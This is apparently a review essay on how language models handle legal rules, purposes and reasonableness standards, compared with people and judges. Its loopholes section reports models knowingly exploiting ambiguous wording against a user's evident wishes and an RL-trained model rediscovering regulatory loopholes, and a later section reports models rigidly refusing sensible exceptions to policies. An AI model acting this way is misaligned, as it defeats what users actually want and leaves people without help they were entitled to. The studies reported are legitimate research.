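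Language models had already done fairly well on cases like these. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight human experiments with GPT-4 and three other models. The models matched people more closely in some experiments than in others, and they tended to exaggerate effects found in people. But the vignettes were on the internet, so the models might have been repeating verdicts from their training data. This worry is reasonable, at least for older models. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), some models hardly changed their ratings when a small change of wording reversed the morality of an act. For example, they disapproved of setting traps for rats as well as for cats.

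### Vignettes the models could not have seen

Nunes and colleagues wrote new vignettes to deal with this problem. In their first experiment, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) judged four rules, which banned dogs from a restaurant, vehicles from a park, shoes indoors and the shooting of wild animals. Each rule had four versions, making 16 cases. Each person saw either the published set or the new one. The experimenters ran each model 240 times, treating each run as a separate participant. The models' training data ended in May 2024 at the latest, before the new vignettes went online.

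Both text and purpose affected every model's verdicts in both sets of vignettes. In the published vignettes, breaking the text added 3.08 points to people's ratings and 3.1 to 4.2 points to the models'. Defeating the purpose added 1.7 to 2.6 points to the models' ratings. In the new vignettes, the effect of text fell to 2.78 points for people and to between 2.6 and 3.5 for the models. The effect of purpose on the models rose to between 2.4 and 3.2 points.

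Nunes and colleagues had designed the two sets to match and had predicted, before collecting any data, that people and models would treat them alike. They still don't know what made the new cases different. Models and people moved in the same direction, which the researchers think suggests that the models picked up on something subtle that is hard to put into words.

The models' sensitivity to purpose in unseen cases is good evidence that they were not just recalling published verdicts. The shift that models and people shared is weaker evidence, because people shifted by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, which was barely statistically significant, while the models shifted much more. A model that had seen the published vignettes in training could also treat the two sets differently for that reason alone.

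### Different instructions and a reversed scale

A model's answers can depend on small details of the prompt, so for the next experiment Nunes and colleagues varied the instructions they gave to four newer and cheaper models (Qwen 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash). Some versions said only that the model was taking part in a study, while others added detailed directions about the format of the answer. The experimenters also reversed the scale in half the runs, so that 1 meant strong agreement. If a model had merely learned to answer 6 or 7 whenever a dog entered the restaurant, its answers on the reversed scale would mean that Joe had not broken the rule.

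None of the models did this. The effects varied in size with the instructions and the scale, but text and purpose both mattered to every model under every variation. The estimated effect of text ranged from 1.75 to 2.72 and that of purpose from 0.80 to 1.19. The new vignettes were online by this time, so the experiment tests how stable the verdicts are but can't rule out that the models remembered the vignettes.

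The models' average ratings also correlated strongly with people's, with a median correlation of 0.91 and a low of 0.78 for GPT-5 Mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Half the cases are easy and text has a large effect on everyone, so even ratings that ignore purpose can correlate strongly with people's. The separate estimates for purpose are therefore much better evidence that the models use it. In an earlier experiment with similar rules, people with time to think said the rule was broken in 96% of cases like Joe's, 67% of cases like Derek's, 26% of cases like Bill's and 6% of cases like Steve's. A reader who ignored purpose would answer 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, which correlates with people's verdicts at 0.93.

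### Time pressure

Those percentages come from *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, in which Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues either gave people four seconds to answer or made them wait 15 seconds and explain themselves. The people who had to wait were more literal. They were more likely to find against someone like Derek and less likely to find against someone like Bill. Flanagan and colleagues think people have a quick moral reaction to a case, and that time to reflect lets them set it aside.

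Nunes and colleagues had the models answer with a single digit, so the amount of computation was the same regardless of the time given in the prompt. They added a reminder to each case that the reader had only four seconds, or had to reflect for 15 seconds. A model repeating the human results should have changed its verdicts as people did, while a model applying the rule would not be expected to change them.

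GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did not change, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus changed but only partly followed the human pattern. The table shows the share of verdicts that found the person had broken the rule.

| | Only text broken, hurried | Only text broken, delayed | Only purpose defeated, hurried | Only purpose defeated, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | 67% | 43% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54% | 70% | 46% | 49% |
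| Claude 3 Opus | 89% | 98% | 18% | 24% |

Both models were more likely to find against people like Derek after the supposed delay, as humans were. But in cases like Bill's, Gemini's judgments barely changed and Claude's shifted in the opposite direction from those of humans.

The reminders affected all four of the newer, cheaper models. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same direction as people, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight after the supposed delay, the opposite of what people do. The reminders' effects appeared only under some versions of the instructions, but the basic effects of text and purpose persisted under all of them.

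Nunes and colleagues suspect that the smaller models rely more on memory. But some of the instructions described the model as a participant in a psychological study, so it may instead have been predicting how a hurried participant would answer. That would also produce a humanlike pattern of answers, without any memory of this particular experiment.

### More reasoning

Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much effort goes into it. This setting changes how much computation the model does, unlike a reminder about the time. In the last experiment, Nunes and colleagues ran five such models at low, medium and high effort, which brought the total to 13 models. Both text and purpose affected all five models' answers at every level.

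Three of the models (GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) showed no detectable change with reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5 became less literal at higher effort. Breaking the rule's text raised its rate of finding a violation by 79 percentage points at low effort and by 69 at high effort. GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, found fewer violations at medium and high effort than at low, by an amount that depended on the type of case. Nunes and colleagues describe both changes as a trend towards purposivism. If so, thinking longer affects these two models in the opposite way to people. But in Claude the analysis detected a drop in the weight of the text and no matching rise in the weight of purpose, so Claude may only have become more lenient.

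The experimenters also looked at a small sample of the models' written reasoning. It was usually based on the rule's wording, even in cases like Bill's where only the purpose was at stake, and it rarely mentioned the purpose. This is odd, because changing whether someone defeated the purpose clearly changed the verdicts. The sample may be too small to mean much, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on a model's stated reasons to tell whether it considered a rule's purpose.

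### Why models agree with themselves

People often disagree about the guide dog, but repeated runs of the same model usually give nearly the same rating. How much a model's ratings vary depends partly on its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks a less likely next word. Earlier researchers set the temperature to zero, left it at the default or chose a value arbitrarily, so it was hard to tell whether the models or the setting caused the lack of variation.

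Nunes and colleagues therefore tried ten temperatures for each model, collected ten answers at each, and kept the temperature at which the spread of answers across the 16 published cases came closest to the spread among people. The best setting was 0.4 for Claude 3 Opus and 1.8 for GPT-4o. They couldn't do the same for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, whose temperature users can't or shouldn't change, so they adjusted reasoning effort instead.

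The calibration helped only partly. In the first experiment, the average standard deviation of the ratings for a case was 1.16 among people, about 0.70 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2, 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o. Only Claude's and GPT-4o's ratings varied statistically significantly less than people's. Some models still gave the same rating in every run of some cases. GPT-4o failed an attention check or gave an unusable answer so often, perhaps because of its high temperature, that the experimenters discarded more than a quarter of its ratings.

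Running a model 240 times is therefore more like asking one person 240 times than asking 240 people. This is a serious problem for a judge who wants to use a model to find out what the public thinks a rule means, since a near-unanimous answer about the guide dog would hide that the public is divided. It matters little for testing whether purpose affects the model at all.

### Purpose, sympathy and disapproval

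A model that clears Derek may not be relying on the purpose of the rule. Struchiner and colleagues also asked about a dog so quiet that it could pass for a teddy bear in its owner's handbag. The volunteers thought it would bother other customers about as little as the guide dog would (2.58 against 2.52 on a seven-point scale). Yet 90% of them said the quiet dog broke the rule, compared with 48% for the guide dog. If the ban exists only to stop pets bothering customers, the two dogs should get the same verdict. People probably excuse the guide dog because its owner needs it, or because they know restaurants normally let guide dogs in. Models' training data also includes text about guide dogs, so they may excuse Derek for the same reasons. This problem affects only one of the four rules, but it is the one people most often use to illustrate the experiment.

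Flanagan and colleagues gave 127 law students rules with either a good purpose or an evil one. In one case, a king sets a speed limit of 30 kilometres per hour, either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. Defeating a good purpose added about two points to the students' ratings, while defeating an evil one added only 0.35, too little to distinguish from zero. The students seem to have reacted more to whether someone had behaved badly than to what the rule-maker wanted.

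In a related experiment that supports this, Flanagan and colleagues varied how the owner treated a well-behaved guide dog. The owner either looked after it properly or carried it in an uncomfortable carrier after surgery. This difference has nothing to do with a ban on dogs, but across this rule and three similar ones, blameworthy conduct of this kind raised the average rating for cases like Derek's from 2.60 to 4.37.

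The same doubt applies to the models, because all four rules that Nunes and colleagues gave them have decent purposes. An unruly monkey defeats the purpose of the ban on dogs, but it is also a nuisance, and a model could react to the nuisance without connecting it to the rule. Changing only the rule's purpose would show whether the model makes that connection. Suppose the restaurant bans dogs because a customer is allergic to dog hair. The monkey then doesn't defeat the purpose, however badly it behaves, but even a well-behaved guide dog does, so a model that follows the purpose should change both verdicts.

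Nunes and colleagues did the reverse, keeping each rule's purpose fixed and changing the conduct. Their results support the second level of policy understanding, using a stated purpose to decide a case, but only for simple rules with a single purpose, and they didn't apply the stricter check of changing that purpose. The results provide little evidence about the first level, because the vignette supplies the purpose. The study doesn't test the third level, inferring a purpose that nobody has stated, or the fourth, weighing policies that conflict. The guide dog brings in a second policy, access for disabled people, but the vignette doesn't mention it and nobody was asked to weigh it.

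### Loopholes

Someone can also follow the words of a rule and deliberately defeat its purpose. *Loopholes* (Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues, 2021) describes this as using the ambiguity of language to do what someone says but not what they want. Doing this well takes some understanding, because a person can't deliberately avoid what the speaker wants without knowing what that is.

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether models exploit ambiguous wording when they have a reason to. In one experiment, the model's instructions told it to keep as many gold rings as it could but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" rings. Handing over one ring arguably complies, though the user almost certainly wanted more. When asked separately what the user wanted, every large model correctly chose more than one, every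 time. Yet Llama 3.1 70B handed over a single item in 318 of 480 trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole, and both models did so even when they had 10,000 items to give away.

Another experiment used invented tax laws. In one, the tax rate depends on whether a client "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity". This is ambiguous for an unmarried client in New York who has donated. If "lives in Texas and is married" is grouped together, the donation alone meets the condition. If "is married or has donated to charity" is grouped together, the client must also live in Texas, and so doesn't meet it. Choi and colleagues ran each case twice, swapping the two tax rates. If a model read the grammar consistently, it would choose the same reading both times, and the client would pay the higher rate once. Qwen 2.5 72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to switch to whichever reading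 gave the lower tax.

These models identified what the user who asked for rings wanted, but they prioritised a goal the experimenters had given them. An agent that works for one party isn't always wrong to read an ambiguous request in that party's favour. Still, the experiment shows that a model can pass a test of recognising a purpose and not act on that purpose. These are older models, and a current one might behave differently.

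Training can lead a model to find loopholes even if nobody mentions them. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated regulatory systems, 32 of them based on real regulations that the authorities had later amended to close a loophole. The researchers removed the amendments and used reinforcement learning to reward a small Qwen model for strategies that did well under the original rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever the model found one, they added a rule against it, so the model had to find another way to improve its score.

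The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed, and 91% of the strategies it found matched one of those loopholes. The untrained model found 54% when sampled many times, so much of this ability was there before training. The results don't show that the model understood what the regulations were for, because the reward measured only how well a strategy did and whether it kept to the rules. The model could find strategies that defeated a regulation's purpose without working out what that purpose was.

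### Purposes that nobody states

Real rules often don't state their purpose. Flanagan and colleagues found that people give a purpose much more weight when a reader could guess it from the rule's words. Each rule in the study, such as a ban on shoes in an apartment, had either an obvious purpose, such as keeping the floor clean, or an obscure one, such as reducing noise. The vignettes stated the purpose in both versions. When the purpose was obscure, people more readily found against someone who broke only the text than someone who defeated only the purpose (3.3 versus 2.6 on a four-point scale). When it was obvious, this preference slightly reversed (2.6 versus 2.8). Whether the person in the story knew the purpose made no difference, so people seem to judge by what a reader of the rule should have been able to guess.

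Some legal tests for models now cover finding the legislative purpose behind a law's literal wording. *LexGenius* (2025), for example, lists this among the abilities it covers. Its questions are multiple choice, which makes the task easier because a model only has to recognise a plausible purpose among the options.

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, come closer to testing inference, although they set out to study flexibility. They gave 303 people and 13 models six policies without the reasons for them and asked whether to make an exception. In one case, a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn, but the company accepts returns only in original condition. The policy is presumably there to stop people returning shirts they have worn or damaged, which this customer hasn't done. About 73% of people would have accepted the return, while the models refused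 the vast majority of the time. OpenAI's o1 simply answered that the shirt was not in its original condition.

People also took the size of a violation into account. When a delivery address was 15 miles outside a company's delivery area, 91% refused to deliver, but 60% agreed when it was a hundredth of a mile outside. The models mostly refused in both cases. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of policy and violation size, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

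This seems to conflict with the results for the dog rule, in which models did take purpose into account. One explanation is that models use a purpose when the prompt supplies it but often fail to infer one. Another is that the tasks differed. Nunes and colleagues asked models whether someone broke a rule, while DiSorbo and colleagues asked them to act, often on someone else's behalf. A customer service agent can see that a policy makes no sense in a particular case and still lack the authority to waive it. A job may also require sticking to the law, as GPT-5 did in every case of an experiment originally designed for judges (*Silicon Formalism*, 2026). Adding only a sentence that states each policy's purpose would help to separate the two explanations. If the models then accepted the torn shirt, they had probably failed to infer the purpose before.

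In some of the cases, lack of authority is a poor excuse for following the rule literally. In one, a friend asks for flour for a birthday cake and says not to spend more than $10, but it costs $10.01. Nearly everyone (92%) would buy it, since the friend obviously wants a cake and set the limit to avoid overpaying. When DiSorbo and colleagues told GPT-4o to decide by the consequences, it declined to buy the flour because going a cent over budget might upset the friend, and it didn't mention that the friend would have no flour for the cake.

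## How models handle standards, sympathy and judicial discretion

In two experiments that researchers first ran on American federal judges, language models followed the law more closely than the judges did. Legal scholars disagree about whether this makes the models better or worse judges. When a case depends on what is "reasonable" and there is no rule to follow, models' answers are fairly close to ordinary people's. But the models' answers vary less, and some are more favourable to governments and companies.

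### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the appeal was based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a United Nations war crimes court. The experimenters varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically, and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent (earlier rulings on the same point of law).

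A judge who cared only about the law would uphold the decision when it agreed with precedent, overturn it when it didn't, and ignore the portrait of the defendant. GPT-4o came close, since precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. The federal judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran then tried prompts meant to make the model act more like a human judge, with little success. They concluded that GPT-4o was a formalist, a judge who decides by the stated law alone.

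### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

For *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case that 61 federal judges had decided. As Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* summarises it, someone gives a friend a lift, they have an accident, and the injured friend sues. The judge has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies, which determines whether damages are capped.

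American courts have two main ways of making this choice. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota's standard is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) told some judges that they sat in Wyoming and others that they sat in South Dakota. The accident happened in one of the two states whose law might apply, and both friends lived in the other.

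| Accident | Both friends' home | Correct law in a Wyoming court | Correct law in a South Dakota court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |

South Dakota's standard favours the home state here because the friends' relationship is centred there, and how much one resident should pay another is mainly that state's concern. The experimenters also made either the injured friend or the driver more sympathetic, for a total of eight versions. The judges had realistic materials and 50 minutes to decide.

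GPT-5 chose the correct law every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5 did equally well under both.

The judges' 52% is about what random guessing would score with two possible answers, but it doesn't mean they were guessing. A judge who always awarded full damages would also be right about half the time, because the correct law includes the cap in only half the versions. So would a judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident, which is correct in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota.

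Klerman and Spamann found signs of both habits. In an earlier version of their paper (2021), they reported that many judges chose full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. In a blog summary posted by Lutzi (2023), they added that the judges somewhat favoured the injured party under both the rule and the standard. Judges who were supposed to apply the standard also tended to follow the older rule about the place of the accident.

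The accident case experiment did not show that judges favoured the more sympathetic party, so the contrast between judges swayed by sympathy and a model that was not appeared only in the war crimes appeal. Both experiments had only about eight judges per version, so either result could be partly chance.

### Whether the judges' departures were errors

*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did, but Posner and Saran accept that the label may be unfair. A judge who applies a standard has some discretion and may use it to depart from the obvious reading. They leave open whether GPT-5's "error-free allegiance to formalism" makes it a better or worse judge than a human.

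There is a strong case for calling the departures errors when a cap on damages is at stake. Legislators who pass a cap have made a trade-off, typically between compensating injured people and keeping insurance affordable. A judge who avoids the cap because it seems harsh replaces the legislators' decision with a personal one, and gives this plaintiff more than another judge would give someone with the same injury. Lawyers also can't tell clients what to expect if the outcome depends on which judge they get. A judge with a good argument that the standard points to the other state can set it out in an opinion for a higher court to review. The higher court can't review that reasoning if the judge quietly chooses the more generous law.

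Posner and Saran took the other side in *Judge AI*. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes them in a column as writing that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". Judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad moral, social or policy results. The rule about the place of the accident is a reasonable one to depart from. If two friends from Nebraska drive near the Kansas border, the size of the passenger's award could depend on whether the car left the road a mile before the border or a mile after it. Most American states have given up the rule, partly because of results like this.

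They also argue that because GPT-4o decided almost exactly as law students did, it must be a worse judge than professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner repeated the point in an April 2026 lecture, asking the audience whether they would want law students to be judges. This argument is weak because students would make poor judges for many reasons, such as not knowing how to run a trial or tell when a witness is lying, and following precedent too closely may not be one of them. Federal judges usually have recent law graduates working for them as clerks, and a question about which state's law applies is the kind of research a judge would give to a clerk.

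Paar (2026) argues more broadly against AI judges, on the grounds that AI falls short in the social skills needed to find the facts, the legal skills needed to assess them, and the ability to give reasoned justifications. Neither of Posner and Saran's experiments tests the social skills, because the model and the judges received the facts in writing. GPT-5's perfect score is some evidence against Paar on the legal skills, at least for a narrow question with an accepted answer.

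In the lecture, Posner suggested that the models are formalist because they learn from judges' published opinions. Those opinions present what Posner calls the "official story", in which the law determined the result, even when fairness or politics also influenced the judge. A model trained on them has little access to these other influences. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tests it. Posner also objected that the reasons a model gives may not be what led to its decision, though by Posner's own account of the official story, the same is true of human judges.

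#### What the accident case can't separate

A wrong verdict in the accident case could come from a mistake, a habit or a deliberate choice, and the pattern of wrong verdicts would help to tell these apart. A judge who wants full compensation will err when the correct law includes the cap. One who applies the older rule out of habit will err only in South Dakota. When a South Dakota judge hears a case about an accident in the state without a cap, the judge should apply the home state's cap, but both the habit and the wish to compensate lead to full damages, so a wrong verdict wouldn't show which was the cause. In a Wyoming court, choosing full damages over the cap looks like a wish to compensate, because the older rule would require the cap.

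Even this would not show whether the judges knew they were departing from the law. One way to find out would be to give half of them a clerk's memo stating the correct answer. If the departures disappeared among the judges who got the memo, they were mostly mistakes. Otherwise, the judges were exercising discretion, and critics could argue about whether they exercised it well.

GPT-5's perfect score is also ambiguous. The model may be unable to depart from the law for the sake of fairness, or this case may not have given it a good enough reason to. Capping an award is much less absurd than fining a tired passenger for falling asleep in a railway station. A better test would make the legally correct result steadily more unjust and record the point, if any, at which each model and each judge departed from it.

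### Why formalist models can still consider purpose

The experiments in which models considered a rule's purpose as well as its text gave the models different information and asked them different questions, so their apparent conflict with these results may not be real.

| | Rules such as "No Dogs Permitted" | War crimes appeal | Accident case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the experimenters varied | Whether someone broke the rule's text and whether they defeated its purpose | Precedent and sympathy for the defendant | Choice-of-law doctrine, place of the accident and sympathy for a party |
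| What they compared answers with | People's judgments | The result that precedent supports | The result that the forum state's law requires |
| Did they set purpose against text? | Yes, in half the cases | No | No |

In the cases about dogs, the rule's stated purpose competed with its text, whereas in the two cases for judges the competing factor was sympathy, which has nothing to do with the law's purpose. A single model could consistently treat a stated purpose as part of what a rule means, ignore a defendant's likeability, and follow precedent, roughly as a careful purposivist would.

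The South Dakota versions of the accident case come closest to testing whether models consider the policy behind a law. South Dakota's standard comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential summary of American law, under which courts consider the policies of the states involved as well as where the parties live and where the accident happened. GPT-5 may have weighed those policies, or it may have learned from the many published cases of this kind that courts usually favour the state where both parties live. Either method leads to the same answer, so GPT-5's score is weak evidence that it can weigh conflicting policies.

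Adding the purpose of the cap to the materials would help separate them. Suppose that in some versions the legislature capped damages to keep premiums low for the state's own drivers, and in others it did so to protect anyone who causes an accident on the state's roads. Under South Dakota's standard, the first purpose is a reason to apply the cap when the friends live in the state, and the second is a reason to apply it when the accident happened there. Under Wyoming's rule, neither purpose should matter. A model that understood both the purposes and the limits on using them would change its reasoning under South Dakota's standard but not its verdicts under Wyoming's rule.

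### What counts as reasonable

The accident case has an accepted answer even under South Dakota's standard, but many standards leave questions without one. For example, a shop has to clean up spills within a reasonable time, and no statute gives the number of minutes. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, a Duke University study, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked people and models for such numbers.

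The researchers used 25 questions, 13 of them from an earlier survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia. The questions covered, for instance, how many weeks late a building project may reasonably finish, how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering, and how long the police should hold a driver at a traffic stop. About half of the 500 human participants gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal amount. The researchers put the questions about reasonable amounts to 26 models from six companies, 20 times each, and told the models to reply with only a number. Both groups had to imagine they were judging in a legal setting.

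The models' answers mostly stayed within the range of people's answers. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on building delays or on how many inappropriate comments a colleague may make before someone should report them. The overall distribution of answers differed on 23 of the 25 questions, but the gap was very large on only four.

To measure whether models tended to give higher or lower answers than people, Patel and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly chosen model answer would exceed a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. A result of 50% means no tendency either way. The result was 52% for building delays and 94% for how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation.

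#### Less disagreement

Models usually disagreed with one another less than people did. Patel and colleagues measured disagreement by finding the median answer to each question and then the answers' median distance from it. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park, this distance was $75 among people and zero among models, at least half of which answered $50. Nearly all the models' answers about a landlord's notice were 24 hours.

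This worried the researchers because a model that always answers 24 hours has turned a standard into a rule. Reasonable notice should depend on whether the landlord is fixing a burst pipe or replacing a carpet. However, the questions gave no such details, so the study can't show whether a model would adjust its answer to the circumstances, which is the main thing a standard requires. A model might answer "24 hours" to a question without details and "immediately" when told about a burst pipe.

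The uniformity also had exceptions. Patel and colleagues list the typical distance from the median for 22 questions, and models varied less than people on 13, equally on four and more on five. On the detention of immigrants, the distance was 60 days among models and eight among people.

#### Leaning towards governments and companies

The larger concern is that, on several questions, the median model gave the government or a company more leeway than the median person did.

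| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
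| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |

Models also allowed the police to track a suspect's car without a warrant for twice as long as people did. But they set a lower fee than people did for a permit to demonstrate, which favours the public over the city. Patel and colleagues say other questions, such as those on product returns and building delays, are harder to classify.

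Some of the lean may reflect knowledge of the law rather than a preference for the powerful. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, which is also the models' median. Many states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. Most people don't know these figures, and the instructions asked for judgments in a legal setting, so a model that repeated the legal limit would look more favourable to the government than the public is. This explanation works less well for the likelihood that a company will pollute again, because no statute sets that number.

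Whether repeating the legal limit is a fault depends on what the user wants. It helps a tenant who asks what the landlord must do, but it misleads a court that wants to know what ordinary people consider reasonable, because the model would present existing law as public opinion.

The models' answers were also closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with a degree than to those of women, non-white people, younger people and people without a degree. Patel and colleagues put all 25 questions on a common scale and measured how closely each model family's pattern of answers matched each group's. The differences were modest, and strong effects were rare on individual questions, but the overall differences were in the same direction for every company's models. A court that used such a model in place of a survey would therefore give slightly more weight to some groups'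 views than to others'.

### What makes conduct unreasonable

Knowing which facts matter is a different skill from naming an amount. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) tested the first skill by repeating, with language models, three published studies of ordinary people's judgments, collecting about 10,000 decisions. The paper opens with *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, in which a man tried to claim a fighter jet that a television advertisement had listed as a prize for collecting Pepsi points. The judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement as a real offer, but had no easy way to find out what its teenage audience thought.

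Asking a model about that case would show little, because its training data probably includes the ruling. Arbel therefore used the design of a drug trial, randomly assigning separate sessions with a model to different versions of a case and comparing the average answers. The sessions share no memory, so one answer can't influence another. Many sessions had a persona, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high school education who leans Democrat, to make the model respond less like an expert. Arbel checked the results on eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1.

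The first study concerned negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Law textbooks often explain it with the Hand formula. If *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it and *L* the loss the accident would cause, a person who skips the precaution is negligent when *B* < *P* × *L*. For example, if a $50 handrail would prevent a 1% chance of a $10,000 injury, the expected loss is $100, so an owner who doesn't install it is negligent. Like ordinary people, the models gave more weight to whether others usually take the precaution than to this calculation.

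The second study was about consent obtained by a lie. People think a lie about the essence of a transaction undermines consent more than a lie about another important fact, even when that fact matters more to the person deceived. The models made the same surprising judgment. In the third study, people considered hidden fees in a contract more enforceable than fair, and so did the models. The models' answers were closer to those of ordinary consumers than to those of legal professionals.

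The contract result suggests that formalism does not always set models apart from people. Ordinary people are also formalists about contracts, at least in believing that signed terms can bind someone unfairly, so a model can become formalist by learning from the public as well as from judges' opinions.

Arbel counts a model as aligned with people if its judgments move in the same direction as theirs, by any amount, when a fact changes. This is sensible because a person and a model may use the same scale differently, but it is a lenient test. The models were better at identifying which facts matter than how much each one matters, and they exaggerated some effects and understated others. The Duke results fit this pattern well, since a model could treat the length of a detention as relevant to whether it is reasonable and still put the limit at 90 days where most people would say ten.

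Random assignment doesn't rule out memorization either, because the three studies were already published. New cases, like the vignettes Nunes and colleagues wrote, would be a stronger test.

Arbel proposes that judges consult models about what is reasonable, much as they consult dictionaries about what words mean, and explain why when they depart from the model's answer. The proposal is most promising as a check on a judge's guess about which facts people care about, and less suitable for setting a number, such as how many days of delay are too many. Arbel also warns that models favour majority views, a particular danger with the reasonableness standard, which feminist scholars have long criticised for treating the "reasonable man" as the reasonable person.

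### Models with different views of contracts

Models can also give conflicting accounts of the policy behind a body of law. Contract scholars have long argued about whether breaking a contract is wrong. Suppose a factory agrees to sell a machine for $10,000, and another buyer then offers $15,000. The first buyer can get the same machine elsewhere for $12,000. If the factory breaks the contract and pays the first buyer the $2,000 difference in damages, it still makes $3,000 more than it would have by keeping the contract, and the first buyer is no worse off.

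On one view, the factory has done nothing wrong, because a contract gives each side the option to perform or pay. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract means only a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't. On the other view, a contract is a promise, and paying damages doesn't excuse breaking it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has argued that a breach can be immoral. The two views can lead to different advice for the factory and different opinions about what remedy the first buyer deserves.

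Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* discusses a 2025 study by Rizner and Matthew Krzus of how models handle breach and remedies. Rizner argues that because models differ on these questions, choosing one is "now an exercise of legal judgment". Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software and so has a commercial interest in persuading lawyers that the choice of model matters. The point is still a good one, because a lawyer who asks a single model whether a client should break a contract may receive one side of an old dispute as if it were settled advice.

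The same problem would be larger in a court or an arbitration service that used one model for every case. Posner and Saran consider it a strength that human judges hold different judicial philosophies, so no single theory of contract decides every dispute. One model would apply its theory to every case, and the parties might not know which one. This could matter soon, because the American Arbitration Association, which runs private alternatives to court, has developed an AI arbitration platform.

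Parties could avoid some of this by choosing the philosophy themselves, for instance by instructing the model to treat contracts as promises. That would work only if the model could apply the philosophy, not just describe it. LePhilBench, a benchmark from October 2026, tests whether models can understand and apply a judge's legal philosophy. To apply the promise view in the factory's case, the model would have to advise against selling to the second buyer, even though the sale would leave the factory $3,000 better off.

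## Whether good performance shows understanding

Good answers about a law don't prove that a model understands the policy behind it, but the usual argument that models can't understand policy is also incomplete. Both sides often fail to separate three claims: that a model can predict legal judgments, that it can reason from policy, and that it has the authority to interpret law. Evidence for one doesn't settle the others.

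### The sceptical argument

The case against understanding has three premises and a conclusion.

1. To grasp a policy is to grasp what a law does in the world and why that matters.
2. Language models learn from text alone.
3. Text records the form of legal argument, but not what laws do.
4. So a model's correct answers reflect patterns in text, not an understanding of policy.

Few people defend every step, but each has supporters. *LexGenius* supports the first step, arguing that sound legal judgment relies on human experience, ethical intuition and an understanding of institutions. But people understand many policies whose effects they know only from reading. A judge who has never been poor can see why bankruptcy law lets a debtor keep a car to get to work. The scores on LexGenius also fit its argument badly. Six legal professionals averaged 88%, while DeepSeek-R1, the best of the 12 models,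 averaged 64%. The model came closest to the professionals on legal ethics (14 points behind) and on law and society (15 points), where experience and values should matter most, and fell furthest behind on applying the law (43 points). The models are old, though, and a language model wrote the questions on ethics and social impact, which may have made them easier for other models.

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, describe language models as next-word predictors trained on samples of language, and acknowledge that the models are later trained on people's ratings. Models therefore don't learn only from text, but the ratings carry little information about what laws do. When someone rates one answer about eviction above another, the model learns which answer people prefer but not how many tenants lost their homes.

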